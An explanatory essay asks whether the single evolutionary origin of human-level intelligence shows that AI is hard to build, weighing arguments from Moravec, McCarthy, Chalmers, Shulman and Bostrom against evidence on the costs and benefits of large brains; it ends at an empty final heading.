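# Does the Rarity of Intelligence in Evolution Show That It Is Hard to Engineer?

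## What is rare about intelligence, and what has been inferred from it?

Human-level intelligence is the general problem-solving, language and cumulative technology found in humans, with each generation adding to the tools and knowledge of the one before. It arose only once on Earth, after about four billion years of life. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to build machines with the same abilities. Since at least the 1970s, some of them, and later some philosophers, have used this history to consider how hard that might be. It seems to support two opposing conclusions. Human-level intelligence may be close to impossible to build, because it took so long to appear and did so only once. But it may be easier for engineers to build than for evolution to produce, because evolution had no plan or understanding and engineers have some of both.

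### What evolved once and what evolved several times

Natural selection produced intelligence. Organisms of the same species differ, and offspring inherit some of the differences. When an inherited difference leads its carriers to leave more offspring, it becomes more common in later generations, and over very many generations such changes add up to new organs and new kinds of organism. Biologists call an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations its fitness. A trait spreads when it raises fitness under the conditions its carriers live in at the time, regardless of whether it might be useful a million years later.

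Separate lineages, or lines of descent, sometimes evolve a similar trait independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, attributes the similarity to adaptation to similar environments rather than to kinship. Her example is primates and cetaceans (whales and dolphins), which live in very different physical surroundings but faced similar social problems. "Evolutionary rarity" can mean either that a trait has few such independent origins or that it took a long time to first appear.

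Human-level intelligence is rare on either measure. Neanderthals and other extinct relatives do not raise the count, since they shared recent ancestors with us and belong to the same lineage, of which we are the only survivors. Complex animal cognition, meaning flexible learning, memory, planning and tool use of the kind seen in apes, crows and octopuses, has evolved in several lineages. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* treats human intelligence as a late and single event, but lists capuchin monkeys, elephants, cetaceans and certain birds as animals that independently evolved mental and social traits very like those of apes, with brains built very differently. The exact number of origins is debatable. Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, consider it an open question how far the brains of octopuses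 and their relatives have any vertebrate equivalent. Even without octopuses, however, several lineages remain.

Human intelligence is rare, but it is doubtful that animal intelligence is, so it matters which one a writer means. *The Cosmic Zoo*, a study of how likely complex life is to evolve, defines intelligence as the ability to integrate experience to anticipate the future. By that definition, intelligence arose independently in several major animal groups after nervous systems evolved. Someone who reserves the word for language and technology would count only one case in the same fossils and experiments.

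### Three things "difficult" can mean

The word "hard" can also mean different things. Something can be hard to find by search, because few of the many possible arrangements work, and a searcher who tries variations and keeps the better ones may never reach one that does. It can be hard to understand and design, so that nobody can say in advance which arrangement would work or why. Or it can need a lot of resources to run, even if it is simple to describe.

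In practice, search can succeed without understanding, as when farmers bred productive cattle for thousands of years before anyone understood genes. A 1976 exchange at Stanford was almost entirely about the difference between understanding intelligence and having enough computing power to run it. Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that AI research was progressing slowly mainly because its computers were too weak. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He then reduced this figure by roughly a factor of ten, since a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the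 image.

John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford AI laboratory, doubted the conclusions of a companion paper in which Moravec made the same case. Both men thought human-level AI was possible, but they disagreed about what made it hard. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) identifies the obstacle as a lack of understanding. McCarthy thought existing ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, while the laboratory's existing computers might be enough if somebody knew how to program them.

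From here on, "engineering difficulty" means the time, knowledge, computation and money people need to build a system with a given ability. The evolutionary record bears most directly on one part of this, how hard such a system is to find by search, and only for the kind of search that natural selection carries out.

### The pessimistic inference

One camp reasons from evolutionary rarity to engineering difficulty. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

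1. Human-level intelligence arose in one lineage, and only after about four billion years of life.
2. A trait with that record is hard for natural selection to produce.
3. What is hard for natural selection to produce is hard for people to build.
4. So human-level AI is hard to build.

Pessimists can cite how few lineages evolved intelligence or how long it took, but the two are not equally good evidence. Moravec marvelled that evolution got from lifeless matter to a technological civilisation in only two billion years. McCarthy replied that most of that time had apparently gone on the lower levels, perhaps even on single-celled life before sex. Programmers don't have to recreate the cell, so the total time may be poor evidence of the difficulty of the steps that matter to an engineer. McCarthy's reply doesn't apply to the count of one lineage, which concerns what happened after complex animals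 already existed.

### The optimistic inference

Moravec himself argued the opposite, that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume, and his argument is among the earliest clear statements of the optimistic case. Vertebrates and molluscs separated very early, and both branches contain species he considered intelligent. His vertebrate examples included birds, cetaceans, elephants and apes.

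Moravec also gave a reason why success in evolution should carry over to engineering. The number of trials needed to find the best assembly of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has forty parts with two variants each, testing every combination takes about a trillion trials. Building it as eight subassemblies of five parts and testing each separately takes 8 × 32 = 256 trials, plus some effort to plan how the subassemblies fit together. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design, but it is feasible to build. Moravec held that biological evolution faces these constraints as much as technology does. If so, whatever evolution has produced must have been reachable in stages of manageable size, and engineers can work in stages too.

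From this he drew a rule in two logically equivalent forms: if a device is too difficult for our technology to design, we should not expect to find it in nature; and if we do find it in nature, designing something equally good is not impossibly difficult. The rule covers anything found in nature, even a device that arose only once, but leaves open how hard it would be to design something nature lacks.

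Moravec's argument has two weaknesses. First, his animals are evidence about complex animal cognition, and he acknowledged that no other species had developed a technological culture. He narrowed the gap between them and us by rating the animals very highly, suggesting that dolphins match us at many kinds of problem-solving and that modern humans are perhaps not the most individually intelligent species on the planet. McCarthy objected to that last remark, and little in the later literature supports it. Second, "not impossibly difficult" is a modest conclusion, but Moravec went on to make the much bolder claim that people could build intelligent machines in about the time other technologies had taken, perhaps reaching human equivalence by the following decade. His argument about stages provides no basis for estimating a date.

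*The Compute Theory of Everything* (Albanie, 2025) repeats the argument with approval, using the separate origins of clever molluscs, birds, cetaceans and primates to show that intelligence is not a fragile accident of primate biology. That is a fair conclusion about animal intelligence, but the human kind is known to have evolved only once, in a primate.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical paper about machines that surpass humans, leaves out the animals and reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long. It follows that people will build such AI before long unless a disaster, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent it stops them. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, a far looser deadline than Moravec's.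 He defends the second premise only briefly, arguing that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster.

Chalmers lists several possible objections to the argument: evolution may have had help from a superior intelligence or from nonmechanical processes, or it may have depended on an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or on an enormous amount of luck. In response, he adds to both premises the qualification that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes evolution had supernatural help must then openly reject the first premise, which few scientists will do.

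The qualification is less effective against the other two objections. Extraordinary luck is still mechanical. By counting it as a kind of miracle, Chalmers turns his first premise, which looked like settled biology, into a claim about odds, which nobody can infer from our existence alone. The qualification also leaves the objection from a complex history unanswered, because someone can accept that evolution was mechanical throughout and still doubt that people could repeat it. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist who commented on the paper, argued that if the evolution of intelligence required enough complexity, artificial evolution might be impossible in the time allowed. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) replies that engineers need only some process that produces an intelligent system and need not re-create the history of life. He admits that he has no knockdown argument,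 and he treats the evolutionary argument as secondary to the argument that people will eventually be able to copy a human brain in a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

### Two versions of the optimistic argument

Chalmers's argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, which conflates two quite different ideas about how engineers would succeed. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished them in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*.

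They call the first version the argument from problem difficulty. It uses evolution as a rough gauge of the problem and leaves the engineers' method open. In paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

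"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the contrasting case, "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so scattered that evolution needs extraordinary luck, succeeding on, say, one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. The inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them, so the second premise does not follow from the first.

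The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, specifies the method engineers would use. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly scores them and makes altered copies of the better ones. This version shares the first two premises but replaces the third and fourth with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our evolutionary past contained. Engineers could then get human-level intelligence by running the search again, without understanding the result.

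Each version of the argument faces a different difficulty. Someone who proposes to rerun the search needs no theory of intelligence but does need enough computation, and Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward rerun would stay out of reach even after another century of improvement in computers at the historical rate. They thought cleverer search would likely reduce the computation by a large amount, but could not say how much. They therefore returned to the argument from problem difficulty, which does not require this computation but depends on the third premise.

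They acknowledge that the premise has little support. One reason to accept it is confidence in human ingenuity, but evidence for that confidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. The confidence also has to be limited, because someone sure enough that AI researchers will find clever new tricks would expect them to solve even problems that blind evolution could not, and would then have no use for evolution as evidence.

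### The link both camps need

The third step of the pessimistic argument and the third premise of the argument from problem difficulty both infer how hard intelligence is for engineers to produce from how hard it is for natural selection. The pessimist claims that if it is hard for selection, it is hard for engineers. The optimist claims that if it is not hard for selection, it is not extremely hard for engineers. Neither claim implies the other, and a person can consistently accept one while rejecting the other and its conclusion.

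McCarthy's comments give a reason to treat the pessimist's and optimist's inferences differently. He took Moravec to be recommending networks of nerve-like units because animals have them, and answered that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". If engineers can reach designs that selection cannot, something may be hard to evolve but easy to build, and the pessimist's inference fails in that case. The optimist's inference could still hold, since engineers might also be able to reach everything evolution can. But the remark does not support that inference, because McCarthy claims only that people have options selection lacks, not that they have all of selection's options, or the time and number of trials to use them.

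Pessimists take the single origin of human-level intelligence as a sign that it was hard for selection to produce, while optimists take it as a sign that it was not. One success is weak evidence for either view without further information, such as how often selection favoured greater intelligence or how many planets never produced it at a human level.

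## How strong is the step from "rare in nature" to "hard to build"?

In *Can SETI Succeed?*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1995) asked whether the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) had any hope of picking up a signal from another civilisation. He guessed that Earth had produced as many as 50 billion species, only one of which had the intelligence needed to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved scores of times. Mayr could think of only two reasons for the difference: selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

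Either reason would have served Mayr's argument, because both would leave few civilisations to listen for. But the difference matters to an engineer. If selection seldom favours high intelligence, its rarity mostly reflects what animals need, and people might still find it easy to build.

### Rarity as evidence

Philosophers have a rule for cases like this, called the Law of Likelihood. An observation supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, applies the rule to a different dispute, about whether evolution would produce the same forms again if it started over. Traits that evolved repeatedly favour the view that it would, while those that evolved once favour the opposite view.

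The same rule applies to engineering. The rarity of intelligence in nature is evidence that it is hard to build only if that rarity is more likely when intelligence is hard to build than when it is easy. The closer these two probabilities are, the weaker the evidence.

Many traits are unique, but nobody supposes that they are hard to make. One of Wong's examples is the duck-billed platypus, which combines egg-laying, a venomous spur and a leathery bill that senses the electric fields of its prey. No other animal has that combination, although streams and ponds like the platypus's are common. Whether a trait is unique also depends on how narrowly we describe it. Many animals fly, but far fewer have the pointed, stiff-feathered wings of a peregrine falcon.

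Human-level intelligence is a combination of abilities, and a combination can't arise more often than its rarest part. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that nearly every ability our technology seems to need, including tool use, abstraction and passing on learned behaviour, exists in some form in other lineages. Combining these abilities may still be the hard part, but the fact that only humans have the full combination is weak evidence for that.

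Mayr's figure of 50 billion species makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Related species share most of their anatomy and way of life, so they provide far fewer than 50 billion independent trials of whether intelligence evolves. Carl Sagan adds, in his reply to Mayr in *The SETI Debate*, that any planet with a technical civilisation would also have had tens of billions of other species. Its inhabitants would therefore find much the same ratio as Mayr did, even if civilisations were common in the galaxy.

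### Why a trait can be rare

A trait may be rare because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence can require more energy and a slower childhood, and that in a deadly environment few animals live long enough for learning to make up for this. A trait may also be rare because other solutions work just as well. Wong describes orchids that get insects to carry pollen to another plant in quite different ways. One species sticks its pollen to insects as they brush past, and another fires it at them. Intelligence is likewise only one way of finding food and avoiding predators. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) observes that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth don't have general intelligence, though long survival is only a rough guide to what selection favours. Neither reason for rarity would stop an engineer, because a machine doesn't have to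 leave more offspring than its neighbours. A thinking machine may also need extra energy, but people can decide to pay for the electricity.

Some traits need a body or a way of life that few lineages have. Mayr thought that only warm-blooded animals had any real intelligence, because brains use so much energy. He also cited a suggestion that our ancestors could not evolve large brains until they had stopped living in trees, which freed mothers' arms to carry helpless infants. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* describes the characteristics of ancestors as the ingredients on which selection works. Engineers choose their own ingredients, and computers don't need parental care, so a shortage of suitable bodies would hardly hinder them.

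Selection can also fail to produce a useful trait because the right mutations never occur or occur in an unhelpful order. How much this matters for engineering depends on why the trait didn't evolve. Sometimes the obstacle is a fitness valley, in which intermediate forms reproduce less well than the forms on either side. Engineers can cross such a valley by continuing to work on a poor prototype. But if very few designs work at all, and nothing about nearby designs shows that they are close, a working design may be as hard to reach by engineering as by selection.

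Lack of time is harder to judge. A trait that takes many improbable steps may not appear before a planet becomes uninhabitable, and engineers would have to solve for themselves any of those steps that involve how a brain works. However, Mills and colleagues propose that humans may have taken so long to appear because the Earth's surface was at first unfit for them and for some of the organisms that had to come before them. Each stage then had to wait for conditions to change, for example for oxygen to accumulate in the atmosphere. Engineers building a computer would not face this delay.

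The first lineage to acquire a trait may also shut out later ones. Bacteria evolved the ability to live on light at least twice, once using a pigment called retinal and once using chlorophyll. Mills and colleagues describe research finding that one system is more efficient per unit of light and the other per unit of protein. Neither can displace the other, but together they leave little room for a third. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* therefore warns against taking rarity as a sign of intrinsic difficulty, since that inference treats each lineage as an independent trial.

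Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupied the niche of dominant tool-user, which would make a second technological species unlikely even if the first had evolved easily. This explains at most part of the rarity. By Mayr's dates the modern human brain is less than 300,000 years old, and humans could not have excluded other species during the hundreds of millions of years of animal life before that.

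An early arrival of this kind doesn't hinder engineers, but Shulman and Bostrom describe another that might. If the first nervous system to evolve had spread everywhere, it could have kept out a different design with more potential. They think engineers could conceivably get stuck on an early design too, although people can switch approaches more easily than evolution can.

Finally, a trait may only look rare because evidence of its other origins has disappeared. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) compared 23 innovations that biologists thought unique, including human language, with 55 others, as UC Davis reported. The supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely to date from more than 540 million years ago, which suggests that some had other origins whose traces have since vanished. Language fits that pattern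 poorly because it is so recent. Mills and colleagues argue that the remains of an industrial civilisation from the distant past might be absent or hard to recognise. Their argument makes an earlier civilisation difficult to rule out, but it isn't evidence that one existed.

### A worked example

Most of these causes could keep intelligence rare even if it were easy to build. Some invented numbers show how much difference that makes.

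Suppose that, before looking at the evolutionary record, someone thinks it equally likely that human-level intelligence is hard to build and that it is easy, so the prior probability of "hard" is 0.5. If it is hard to build, the chance of finding it rare in nature is 0.95. If it is easy to build, the chance is still 0.7, because intelligence may not pay, or may need an unusual body, or may have been shut out by an early arrival. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

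Probability of "hard", given rarity = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58

Learning that intelligence is rare has moved this person from 50% to 58%. That is some evidence, but not much.

Now suppose that biologists somehow established that greater intelligence pays in almost every way of life. Low payoff could no longer account for the rarity. If intelligence were also easy to build, we would expect many lineages to have it, and the chance of finding it rare might fall from 0.7 to 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged:

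Probability of "hard", given rarity = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Intelligence is equally rare in both calculations, which differ only in why it is rare. The strength of the pessimistic inference therefore depends on that explanation. Evidence that intelligence is useful to animals should make us more pessimistic about building it, because it removes the explanation that few animals have intelligence because most would gain little from it.

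The numbers are easy to dispute. Someone who started with a probability of 0.2 would end at 0.25 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. Someone who thinks the first intelligent species usually prevents others from evolving should not lower the 0.7 as far as 0.1, however useful intelligence is. The example also ignores the bias from our own existence, which guarantees that we will find at least one case of intelligence evolving on our planet.

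### From hard to evolve to hard to build

The figure of 0.1 is also reasonable only if things that are easy for people to build are usually easy for selection to produce. Otherwise, intelligence could benefit organisms almost everywhere and be easy to build, yet still be rare because it is hard for selection to produce. So someone who proved that intelligence is hard for selection to produce would still have to show that it is hard for people to build.

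The best argument for that step is that natural selection and engineers search the same space of possible designs. If workable designs are as scattered as in Shulman and Bostrom's "Hard Intelligence" case, the scatter is a property of the designs themselves. It would hinder engineers too, since much of engineering is trial and error. Foresight would help only if engineers had a theory good enough to predict where workable designs lie.

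On the other hand, one search of a space can be far harder than another if the two start in different places and move by different rules. Each of our ancestors had to survive and reproduce with a body only slightly different from its parents'. Engineers can discard a whole design and start again, or borrow a part from an unrelated machine. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could also give candidate programs intelligence tests that gradually get harder. The value of these advantages depends on how good a designer natural selection is, but they give a reason to expect that some things would be hard for selection and fairly easy for people.

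Both arguments seem right about part of the difficulty. Engineers are likely to face the same problem as evolution if workable designs are scarce and isolated, but probably not if the obstacle was a fitness valley or the limits of an inherited body. We can't tell from the rarity of intelligence alone which of these obstacles limited its evolution.

The strength of this step depends on how often things that are easy for engineers are hard for selection. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the prior is 0.5 and that intelligence is advantageous almost everywhere. Suppose also that an advantageous trait has a 0.95 chance of being rare if it is hard for selection to produce and a 0.1 chance if it is not, and that 90% of the things that are hard for engineers are hard for selection. If only 10% of the things that are easy for engineers are hard for selection, the rarity of intelligence raises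 the probability that it is hard to build from 0.5 to about 0.82. If 60% are, the probability rises only to about 0.59, and even conclusive proof that intelligence was hard for selection to produce would raise it only to 0.60.

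## Is intelligence rare because it seldom pays?

Mayr's first possible reason for the rarity of high intelligence was that selection does not favour it. On this explanation, intelligence is rare because in most ways of life it would leave an animal with fewer offspring. A slightly larger brain may help its owners raise more young by finding more food or escaping more predators, but they also lose young because they have to grow and feed it. The larger brain spreads only if the gain exceeds the loss. An animal might therefore have many uses for a better brain and still leave more offspring with the one it has.

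### The cost of a brain

An adult human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20–25% of its energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the energy share at about 8% for monkeys and apes and 3–4% for most mammals. Gram for gram, brain tissue needs over 22 times as much energy as muscle, according to *Brains and guts in human evolution*. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, the cells that carry its signals. The human brain has about ten times as many neurons as we would expect in a rodent brain of the same size.

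The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain burns from birth to adulthood. They found that at its childhood peak, the brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of its total daily energy needs. The body grows most slowly at the same ages. As the brain's demand then falls, growth speeds up in proportion until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as support for the idea that children grow slowly because their brains use so much energy. The matching ages can't prove this, but they are what the idea predicts. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that growing this way keeps human bodies smaller, more vulnerable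 and less productive for longer.

Such a delay is a greater disadvantage where life is dangerous. Suppose a larger brain postpones an animal's first breeding by two years and does not change its yearly risk of death. If 90% of animals survive each year, 81% of those alive at the earlier breeding age will still be alive at the later one. To make up for the losses, the survivors must raise about 23% more young per year (1/0.81 ≈ 1.23). If only 60% survive each year, just 36% reach the later age, and they must raise nearly 2.8 times as many young per year. Better foraging might produce the first increase but seems unlikely to produce the second. The required increase would be smaller if the larger brain also improved the animal's chances of survival.

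### How animals pay for large brains

Brains use a lot of energy, but Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, reported no significant correlation between brain size and resting energy use in humans and other large-brained mammals, after allowing for body size. The energy for a larger brain therefore had to come from savings elsewhere in the body. The gut and liver use as much energy as the brain, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler proposed that as our ancestors moved to better food, their guts shrank and the energy saved went to their brains.

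If mammals in general free up energy for large brains this way, species with larger brains for their size should have smaller guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, looked for this pattern in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After controlling for fat-free body mass, they found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts, or smaller versions of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes this result as refuting the hypothesis. The comparison did reveal a trade-off between brain size and fat reserves, as Potts (2011) notes in *Big brains explained*. Storing energy as fat and having a brain good at finding food may be alternative ways to survive a food shortage.

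The expensive-tissue hypothesis has not been refuted for every animal. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, larger brains go with smaller guts and greater parental investment. The human case is still open. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry to test whether investment in the brain reduces investment in other tissues. The estimated effect was negative both for organs and muscle (−0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.13 to 0.23) and for fat (−0.56, from −2.46 to 2.28). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no trade-off. The study also left out the gut, which moves too much during a scan to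 be measured reliably.

These mixed results fit a broader "expensive brain" account, which does not depend on any one organ. According to *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, a lineage can support a larger brain by spending less energy on other things or by taking in more energy overall. Karin Isler, who helped develop the account, thinks our ancestors did both, through a year-round supply of rich food such as tubers or meat, an efficient way of walking, and communal child care (reported by Medical Xpress, 2011). Ape mothers, who get no help, can raise an offspring only every five to eight years, whereas help allows humans to have both a huge brain and more frequent children. National Geographic reports that none of these energy savings is unique to humans, and that Navarrete thinks their combination drove the evolution of our brain, though nobody has yet confirmed this.

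Isler and van Schaik conclude in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that if intelligence has many benefits that are available almost everywhere, most of the variation in relative brain size among living primates may come from differences in their ability to avoid the drawbacks of a larger brain. Many animals might then have a use for intelligence but be unable to support the brain it requires. So evidence that intelligence is useful to animals does not by itself rule out the low-payoff explanation, because selection depends on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

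### What animals gain

David Klotz, in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites a comparison of bird species by Sol and colleagues (2007), in which species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates in the wild. This supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that a larger brain helps an animal cope with new problems in its environment.

Causation could also run from long life to large brains, because species that already live long lose less by spending extra years growing and learning. Breeding experiments can better separate cause from effect. Even if larger brains do lower death rates in the birds that have them, small-brained birds might gain less from the same change, which may be why their ancestors' brains stayed small.

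Klotz also cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016), who found that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Humans cause much of the danger to mammals today, so the risk may have been different when these brains evolved, although slower reproduction would have been a disadvantage then too.

The benefits of a large brain seem to depend on how an animal lives. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared several possible explanations of brain size in primates and carnivores. Primate brain size was consistently associated with ecological factors, especially diet, and there was some evidence for an association with social life. In carnivores, the most notable factor was the size of an animal's home range. If the best brain size depends on an animal's way of life, we should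 expect many animals to do best with a small brain.

We should also expect brains to shrink where a large brain is no longer a net advantage. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that mountain populations of two groups of rodents, *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*, have smaller brains than lowland populations. Brain tissue needs a steady supply of oxygen and fuel, which may be harder to provide at high altitude. Chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern appears in two separate groups, but this does not show directly that smaller-brained animals left more young in the mountains.

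Bats may make a similar trade with a different organ. The rodent study cites a finding that bats with larger testes have smaller brains, though this relationship does not hold across mammals. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) discusses fossil evidence that human brains have shrunk within roughly the past 10,000 years. Technology advanced enormously over the same period, so smaller brains need not mean less capable people. Brain size is a useful measure of the resources an animal devotes to intelligence, but it tracks the resulting ability only roughly.

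### Which problems favoured the human brain?

Correlations between species don't show what made a very large brain worth having for our ancestors. Large groups might favour large brains, for example, or large brains might make large groups possible. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a mathematical model of how an individual grows to try to separate the possibilities.

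The model follows females from birth. At each age, a female divides the energy available for growth among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills, which help her obtain more energy. González-Forero and Gardner used published measurements, mainly from earlier work by Kuzawa and others, to set how much energy each tissue needs for maintenance. They then let the pattern of growth evolve and compared the resulting adults with real humans.

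Females in the model obtain energy by meeting four kinds of challenge:

- ecological challenges, which they face alone, such as finding food;
- cooperative challenges, which they face with a partner;
- competition with another individual;
- competition between groups, in which two partners face another pair.

González-Forero and Gardner tried the full range of combinations of these challenges. The closest match to *Homo sapiens* came from a mix of 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of about 1.28 kg, compared with about 1.31 kg in real women.

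These percentages describe how often individuals face each kind of challenge, not how much each kind contributed to brain growth. In the model's reconstruction of human evolution, ecological challenges account for all of the brain's growth, and social challenges shrink it. Cooperation reduces brain size because an individual can rely on her partner's skills and put less energy into her own brain. Competition between individuals can produce large brains, but on bodies smaller than ours. If competition is too frequent, energy becomes so hard to obtain that individuals do best by reproducing early and hardly growing a brain at all.

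In the model, however, hard ecological problems lead to human-sized brains only if learning remains highly useful as skills accumulate. If each new skill adds much less than the last, a very large brain is not worth maintaining. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept learning worthwhile, because people who can draw on what others have discovered always have something useful left to learn. This could help explain why intelligence is rare, since many animals have trouble finding food but few can learn from a large body of knowledge built up over generations.

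That suggestion goes beyond the model. McElreath notes that the model does not represent culture, so its connection with culture remains speculative. Some results also depend on details such as exactly how skill affects reproduction. And because the model is meant to explain brain size only in humans, McElreath sees no clear implication for the evolution of intelligence in other species. The model may help explain why large brains were a net benefit to our ancestors, but it cannot establish that they would not have been one to dolphins or crows.

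A later version changes the interpretation. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the evolution of the brain over time instead of calculating only the end result. Starting from the body and brain sizes of australopithecines, early relatives of our species, the model again reaches human-sized brains. But selection in it acts directly on only one trait, the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. In words, the equation for the brain is:

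Change in brain size = supply of mutations × the sum, over all ages, of (genetic covariance between brain size and follicle number at that age × effect of follicle number at that age on fitness)

The genetic covariance is positive when mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. If the covariance is zero at every age, the brain does not evolve. The equation has no term for a direct benefit of a larger brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain in this model as a "spandrel", a by-product of selection for something else.

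The payoff of intelligence still matters despite this result, which follows largely from how the model defines reproduction. The model keeps survival constant and makes fertility depend directly on follicles alone, so selection can act directly only on them. A larger brain can still affect fertility indirectly, through development, because skills determine how much energy a female has for growth. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles count these indirect effects, larger brains usually raise fitness early in the expansion and slightly lower it by the time they reach human size.

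In the newer version, the benefit depends on an animal's ancestry as well as its surroundings. The same conditions that produce human-sized brains from large-bodied ancestors can make brain size collapse if the ancestors had small bodies. So if two species faced the same problems, only one of them could end up evolving a larger brain.

The model has 26 parameters, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say 12 of them come from data. They or their predecessors chose others by hand, some to make the growth curves fit. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species, but some of its paths to those sizes are implausible. The predicted brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles, and the predicted Neanderthals reach their full brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate. An earlier analysis by other researchers concluded that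 direct selection for brain size must have driven the expansion. The disagreement is unresolved, and for now the models are better evidence of what could have favoured large brains than of what did.

### Long-lived lineages without general intelligence

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz argues that humans overrate general intelligence because they judge success by the things intelligence is good at, such as technology. He proposes a more neutral measure, which is how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for billions, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old.

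Klotz's second line of evidence comes from mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the animals most likely to survive were small, ate a varied diet, and lived in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammal brains grew larger afterwards, as mammals took over ways of life that the dinosaurs had left vacant. Klotz adds that humans have invented several ways to destroy themselves. He concludes that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative.

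The argument has a serious weakness as an explanation of rarity, because a trait that brings more offspring now will spread even if it later makes the lineage more likely to die out. Klotz distinguishes individual fitness from the persistence of a species, but he considers persistence the right standard for judging intelligence as an evolutionary strategy. Persistence could affect rarity if intelligent species kept evolving and then dying out, but we have no evidence of such species apart from our own extinct relatives.

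The comparison is also uneven. Horseshoe crabs are a group of several genera, while *Homo sapiens* is one species, and mammals as a group also survived the asteroid. General intelligence appeared so recently that no lineage could have had it for 450 million years, so a list of the oldest lineages would look the same whether or not intelligence was useful. Klotz himself says that 300,000 years is far too short a record to judge by, which also makes it too short to count as evidence against intelligence.

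The survivors show that animals and microbes can succeed in many ways of life without general intelligence. As McElreath writes, "Most organisms are brainless but thriving." The low-payoff explanation requires this to be true, but it also requires that more intelligence would seldom have helped these organisms do better. A horseshoe crab can do well with a simple nervous system and might, for all we know, do better with a slightly more complex one.

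### Consequences for engineering

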